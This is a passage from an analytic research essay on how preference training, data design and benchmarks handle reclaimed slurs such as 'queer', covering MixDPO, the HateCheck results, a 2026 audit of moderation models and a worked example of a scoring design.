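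A model can use the spread to avoid risk by ranking replies on a very low percentile of their scores, near the worst score that anyone would give them. With ordinary training, the model ranked the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, and this method lowered the share to 13%. But it could also penalize reclaimed words that most judges accept. Suppose a reply that keeps "queer" has an average score of 1.5 and a spread of 2, while a reply that replaces it has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.3. Their 1st percentiles are about −3.2 and 0.3, so the method favors replacing the word, although judges prefer keeping it on average.

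MixDPO, from January 2026, models how strongly people feel. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses a fixed number, β, for how sharply choices follow a difference in reward. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace it with a distribution that the model learns during training:

chance that A beats B = average over β of 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

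This improved overall alignment performance by 11.2 points for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. On PRISM, it also raised the average across demographic subgroups for a measure of how strongly the model favours the replies people chose, without requiring data on anyone's group. Imai and colleagues had found that under ordinary training, the model tended to score below the overall average on this measure for education groups with few comparisons.

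MixDPO can't handle reclaimed words, though, because β is always positive. If r(B) is higher than r(A), B is the better reply for every value of β. People can differ in how much they prefer B, but nobody can prefer A except by chance. With reclaimed words, the preference often reverses, since the same judge may want to keep the f-word for a gay user and replace it for a straight one.

| Method | Uses the judge's identity | Uses the speaker's identity |
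|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Yes, individual and group | No |
| Group-conditioned reward | Yes, group | Only if the judge is also the user |
| Personalised reward | Yes, individual | Only if the judge is also the user |
| *Demographic Pluralism* | Yes, but simulated | No |
| Distributional preference learning | No | No |
| MixDPO | No | No |

### A record for one comparison

The data would have to describe the speaker and the judge separately. There are partial precedents. TensorFlow's *md_gender_bias* describes a data set that distinguishes the gender of the speaker, the person addressed and the person spoken about. Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) built FairPrism, a set of 5,000 AI-generated texts labelled for harms relating to gender and sexuality. It allows for context and for disagreement between annotators.

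A record for the lesbian's post might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Make this post to my friends more cheerful: "There's a new queer on the third floor" |
| Word and role | "queer", in text the model drafts for the user |
| Speaker | The user, in-group for "queer" (supposed) |
| Audience | Friends who know her |
| Reply A | "There's a new queer on the third floor, hooray!" |
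| Reply B | "There's a new LGBTQ+ neighbour on the third floor, hooray!" |
| Judge | Number 214, in-group for "queer", aged 68, doesn't use the word herself |
| Question | Which reply is better for this user, in your own opinion? |
| Choice | A |
| Main reason | The word |
| Date and place | March 2026, Manchester |

The speaker is hypothetical, as in QueerReclaimLex, so the same judge could see the same replies again with a straight user who dislikes gay people, and might then choose B. Without the speaker field, her two choices would seem to contradict each other. The "main reason" field shows whether her opinion was about "queer" or "hooray".

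A reward model can learn from these records with the usual Bradley–Terry training. The only change is that it receives the role, the speaker and the judge along with the text. To score a reply for a real user, a developer fills in what is known about the speaker and averages over judges:

score = sum over judges of (weight of judge × reward of the reply for this role, speaker and judge)

Annotators judge each request in the situation given by the speaker field, and the weights determine how much each annotator's judgment counts. The speaker field needs an "unknown" value because most users never say what group they belong to. Some annotators should see the request without any information about the user, so that the model also learns what people prefer in that case.

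### Small groups, stereotypes and disagreement

Recording all this leaves much less data for each combination of role, speaker and judge. Three roles, three kinds of speaker (in-group, out-group and unknown) and two kinds of judge make 18 combinations for each word. Collecting 20 choices for each combination on each of 20 prompts takes 7,200 choices for one word and 72,000 for ten words. The larger figure is almost a third of the number of choices in Community Alignment.

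Partial pooling can reduce the number by moving a small group's result towards the overall one:

estimate = (n × group's share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of answers from the group, and k is larger when groups usually agree. If gay judges keep a word 90% of the time, judges overall keep it 39% of the time, and k is 10, the estimate is 56% with five answers from gay judges and about 82% with 50. The estimate moves toward the group's own rate as the group gives more answers, but with very few answers it stays close to the overall rate, even when the group's members agree with one another.

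Group fields can also encourage stereotyping. If a field records that a user is gay, a model might call him "queer" in answers on unrelated topics, such as tax returns. The results of Basoah and colleagues suggest that many users would dislike this. Identity also doesn't predict people's interests very reliably. Kirk and colleagues tested 638 links between demographic groups and conversation topics in PRISM, and only 73 were significant. As with posts, it is safer to use the speaker field only when the user has written an identity term or asked for one.

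When members of a group disagree about a term, whose view should govern depends on whether the model is interpreting a user's words or drafting words for her. When it interprets a lesbian user's message, it has to work out what she meant. Other lesbians' views are evidence of that, but what she says next is usually better evidence. When it drafts for her, her own preference should normally come before the group's, because she will be the speaker. If she never calls anyone queer, the model shouldn't put the word in her card just because 90% of lesbians use it. A user's preference isn't always enough to justify a draft, however, because some users want help humiliating someone, such as a neighbour.

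The group's view matters most when a model generates text in its own voice, because all the group's members interact with the same model. Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 10 to 100 people from PRISM, let each panel choose its favourite language model and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Larger and more representative panels gave better results, especially for minorities. The panels chose between whole models, but the same reasoning favours asking a broad range of queer people, including older ones, how a model should use "queer".

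If they are divided, a reasonable default is for the model to call a user by an identity term like "queer" only after the user has used it for themselves, and to avoid slurs such as the f-word in its own voice. This means a lesbian who likes being called queer has to use the word first, but it spares one who remembers it as a playground insult from having to ask the model to stop.

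## Testing whether a system reads reclaimed words correctly

After training a system, a developer still has to check whether it treats the lesbian's post about the "new queer on the third floor" differently from her hostile colleague's. Most published tests can't show this, because they give each text a single correct label. They can measure how often a system mistakes friendly uses for insults, but only if the labels are right.

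### HateCheck, then and now

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *HATECHECK*, built a set of 3,728 short texts to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. It includes 81 reclaimed uses of slurs, such as "I'm the freshest [n-word] in the room", and 144 hateful ones. They tried it on two versions of the language model BERT and two commercial products:

| Model | Reclaimed uses flagged | Hateful uses flagged |
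|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| BERT, second training set | 66.7% | 41.0% |
| Perspective API | 71.6% | 66.0% |
| SiftNinja | 81.5% | 50.0% |

None of the four flagged the hateful uses more often than the reclaimed ones. The two sets may contain a different mix of slurs, which could explain part of the gap.

Around the same time, researchers at InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found that Perspective API rated many drag performers' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Comparing accounts reveals a pattern, but it doesn't show which posts the software rated wrongly.

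Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its influence will last longer because researchers have used its scores to filter training data for language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 research papers that did so. Those filters probably removed some of the friendly in-group posts that newer models could have learned from.

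Newer systems do far better on HateCheck. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) report in *Classification is a RAG problem* that OpenAI's moderation model caught every hateful case. If only its hate categories are counted, it wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 non-hateful cases. Even if all 23 errors involved reclaimed slurs, the model got 58 of the 81 reclaimed-slur cases right.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Each had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful cases, above 0.95. But one of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged eight of the HateCheck cases about Black people that contain reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 125 non-hateful cases about Black people, and 96 of these come from templates it uses for every group, so at most 29 contain reclaimed slurs.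 GLM's error rate on them was therefore at least 8 in 29, or about 28%.

No published test of reclaimed words appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. They would probably do well on HateCheck, but that would be weak evidence that they read reclaimed words correctly. The set has been public for years, so newer models may have seen it in training. It also contains only easy cases. HateCheck excludes anything that needed context beyond the text, as well as cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label and others from the same templates. Agreement among the annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.93.

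### The November 2026 audit

Chance and Chang used harder material, the 300 posts that in-group annotators had labelled for *IYKYK*. They tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models, with Perspective API for comparison. Most of the models are from 2024 or earlier.

The first prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The second defined both terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang instead added to its policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. They also had to convert the outputs of moderation models that don't return a "reclaimed" or "derogatory" label.

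| System | Output counted as "derogatory" | Effect of the added text on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemma 2 | The model's own label | Rose |
| Llama 3, WildChat | The model's own label | Fell |
| Omni-Moderation | The model's own label | Rose |
| ShieldGemma | Probability of a violation above 0.5 | Rose from 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Unsafe" | Not tested |
| WildGuard | "Harmful request" | Not tested |
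| Perspective API | Identity-attack score of at least 0.7 | Not tested |

(Chance and Chang report labels and written reasons from Omni-Moderation, although they also describe it as a model that returns scores. It's unclear what produced them.)

Agreement with the annotators' majority label was poor. Across the three words together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the best was 0.04. With only 100 posts per word, a kappa can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the negative scores probably reflect chance-level agreement rather than systematic disagreement.

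About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, both with the second prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, and its accuracy of 37% implies that it missed about a tenth of the derogatory ones, so it was slightly more likely to flag a reclaimed post than a derogatory one. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to moderate conversations with chatbots, so the comparison is a little unfair.

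The second prompt added definitions and an in-group author together, so the audit can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether the models adjust to who is speaking, because no prompt described an out-group author.

The second prompt changed the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", a word that appears only in that prompt, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory. More specific earlier terms, such as "affectionately" for the b-word, were no longer among the leading terms. But a model can repeat a definition without applying it. Similarly, Wang and Song gave four models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and two of them still missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups.

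### What ShieldGemma's improvement means

ShieldGemma's rise from 0.45 to 0.64 was the largest overall gain in the audit. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to a uniform fall in the model's scores and conclude that the model got no better at telling the two uses apart.

Their figures show that the fall wasn't uniform. On average, scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, a difference in the right direction. The pattern also varied by word:

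| Word | Fall for reclaimed posts | Fall for derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| b-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| f-word (estimated) | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| All three | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The f-word estimates assume that each word supplied a third of the reclaimed posts and a third of the derogatory ones, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If the estimates are roughly right, the added statement helped a good deal with the f-word, helped little with the n-word and made results slightly worse for the b-word.

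Unequal falls don't prove that the model improved, however, because the same shift in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), changes a probability near 1 less than one near 0.5. Suppose the added statement lowers the log-odds of every post by 0.6. A post that scored 0.60 then drops to 0.45, but one that scored 0.95 drops only to 0.91. If the derogatory posts started with higher scores, they would fall less on average even though the ranking of the posts didn't change.

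A better check would be to measure, before and after the change, how often a randomly chosen derogatory post scores higher than a randomly chosen reclaimed one. This measure, called AUC, stays the same if all the log-odds move by the same amount, and rises only if the model gets better at separating the two kinds of post. A higher F1 doesn't show better separation, because a model can raise its F1 by answering "reclaimed" more often. Always giving that answer would score about 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's score even after its improvement.

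Chance and Chang are right that the gain in F1 is poor evidence of better judgment, but they haven't shown that judgment didn't improve.

### Problems with the reference labels

The audit's correct answers come from a majority vote of annotators who were told to suppose the author was in-group. When Chance and colleagues told the same annotators to assume nothing about the author, they judged the use derogatory in 58% of their answers. A use can be both reclaimed and derogatory, but the audit treats the two as opposites.

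This matters most for the first prompt, which doesn't mention the author. It resembles the question without an assumption, but Chance and Chang scored the models' replies against annotators' answers to the question with one. A model that perfectly matched the answers given without an assumption would call about 58% of posts derogatory. Only about 41% are derogatory according to the audit's labels, so the model would be marked wrong on at least 17% of posts.

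There is a further mismatch for the moderation models, which classify posts by whether they break a policy. A fairer standard for these models would have been the annotators' answers about which posts a model should report.

A more serious problem with the n-word labels is that annotators agreed on whether a use was reclaimed at all only about as often as they would by chance (alpha = −0.025). A majority vote still produces a label for every post, but a second panel of Black annotators could well produce a different set of labels.

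A standard formula estimates how closely the average answers of two panels would match. If each panel has k annotators, the expected correlation between their averages is:

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

| Word | Annotators | Alpha | Expected correlation between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 9 | 0.211 | 0.71 |
| f-word | 6 | 0.096 | 0.39 |
| n-word | 6 | −0.025 | About 0 |

The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang acknowledge that the annotators disagreed, but also see the ranking as consistent with AI systems that favour the language of dominant groups. That may be true, but a model that understood all three words equally well would probably show the same ranking when scored against these labels, because no model can reliably match labels that are close to random.

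Overall flagging rates are more trustworthy evidence of a problem because they don't depend on which label each post received. Annotators wanted only 24% of the posts with the n-word reported if the author was in-group. WildGuard flagged nearly all of the posts, so it would remove far too many in-group posts no matter which ones belong in that 24%.

### Errors that an average hides

A single score can also conceal which kind of mistake a system makes. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, describe an entry in the shared task on reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms. Its overall scores in English and Spanish were similar, but its errors were not:

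| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 for the two labels | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Reclaimed posts missed | 68% | 13% |
| Other posts wrongly called reclaimed | 7% | 27% |

A platform that protected only the posts this system recognised as reclaimed would fail to protect most people reclaiming a word in English. In Spanish, it would protect most of them, but also about a quarter of everyone else's posts. Accuracy is no more informative, because the system classified about 88% of the English posts correctly, while a program that labelled no posts as reclaimed would have classified about 91% correctly.

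Scores from that task are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the annotators agreed. Ferrando and colleagues report an alpha of 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The best text-only scores follow the same order, at 0.90, 0.78 and 0.64. The winning English system used Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model than any in the audit, so the low score isn't simply due to an older model. But Italian also had the most reclaimed examples, and annotators nearly always gave some of its slurs the same label, so agreement can't be the whole explanation.

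### Varying the speaker

A better test would show a system the same text several times and change only the information about the author. Wang and Song did this for the target of a statement, replacing "women" with "trans people" and changing nothing else. To vary the author instead, the test would show "There's a new queer on the third floor" once with an in-group author, once with an out-group author and once with no information about the author.

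The third version is worth including because systems differ in what they assume about an unidentified speaker. Kim and colleagues asked five models for jokes with and without stating the speaker's identity. DeepSeek's refusal rate for jokes about straight people was 24 percentage points lower when the speaker was identified as a lesbian. Grok's rate differed by about one point.

If the test gave only the author's group membership, a system could pass by clearing every in-group author and flagging everyone else. Some versions should therefore include an earlier message that reveals the author's attitude. The test would then cover the resentful gay man and the friendly straight neighbour as well as the lesbian and her colleague.

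Annotators should see what the system sees and answer the same question, with "can't tell" as an option for both. For each word, the designer would recruit two panels from the group the word names. The first panel's answers become the reference labels. The designer then scores the second panel's answers against those labels, in the same way as the system's, to measure how well members of the group do on the test.

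The test words also have to come from the community. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which adapts HateCheck to Southeast Asian languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs for languages that don't have them, so a high score in those languages doesn't measure how well a system reads reclaimed words.

It is also useful to report the share of texts for which a system labels both the in-group and the out-group version correctly. This figure would add a lot here, although Wang and Song found that such a figure added almost nothing to ordinary accuracy on HateCheck's existing pairs. If the correct label changes with the author, a system that ignores the author always gets one version right and the other wrong, so its accuracy on those texts is 50% but its score for pairs is zero.

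### A worked score sheet

Suppose a designer tests one system on 100 texts containing "queer" and 100 containing the n-word, each with an in-group and an out-group author. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the system's result before the slash and the second panel's after it.

| Word and author | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Kappa with first panel |
|---|---|---|---|
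| "queer", in-group | 9 / 9 of 90 | 4 / 3 of 10 | 0.41 / 0.47 |
| "queer", out-group | 20 / 8 of 40 | 6 / 9 of 60 | 0.42 / 0.65 |
| n-word, in-group | 60 / 16 of 80 | 2 / 16 of 20 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| n-word, out-group | 27 / 6 of 30 | 3 / 14 of 70 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

The system's overall accuracy of 67% doesn't show where it fails. On in-group uses of "queer", it does about as well as the second panel. When the author is from outside the group, it flags half of the harmless posts, so it would often remove posts like the friendly neighbour's.

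For the n-word, the system's kappa is 0.07 whether the author is in-group or out-group, but the two results mean different things. When the author is out-group, the second panel's kappa is 0.56, so the system is missing a distinction that people can make. When the author is in-group, the second panel's kappa is zero, so we can't tell which of the 60 posts flagged by the system but not by the first panel are really mistakes. The system is still clearly too strict in this case, because it flags 78 of the 100 posts while each panel flags 20.

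A real test would need more posts than this. The system missed two of 20 harmful in-group posts, or 10%, but with so few posts the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 30%. To estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, a designer needs about 140 such posts if the rate is near 10% and about 380 if it is near 50%. Harmful in-group posts are the hardest to find in such numbers because most friendly communities produce few.
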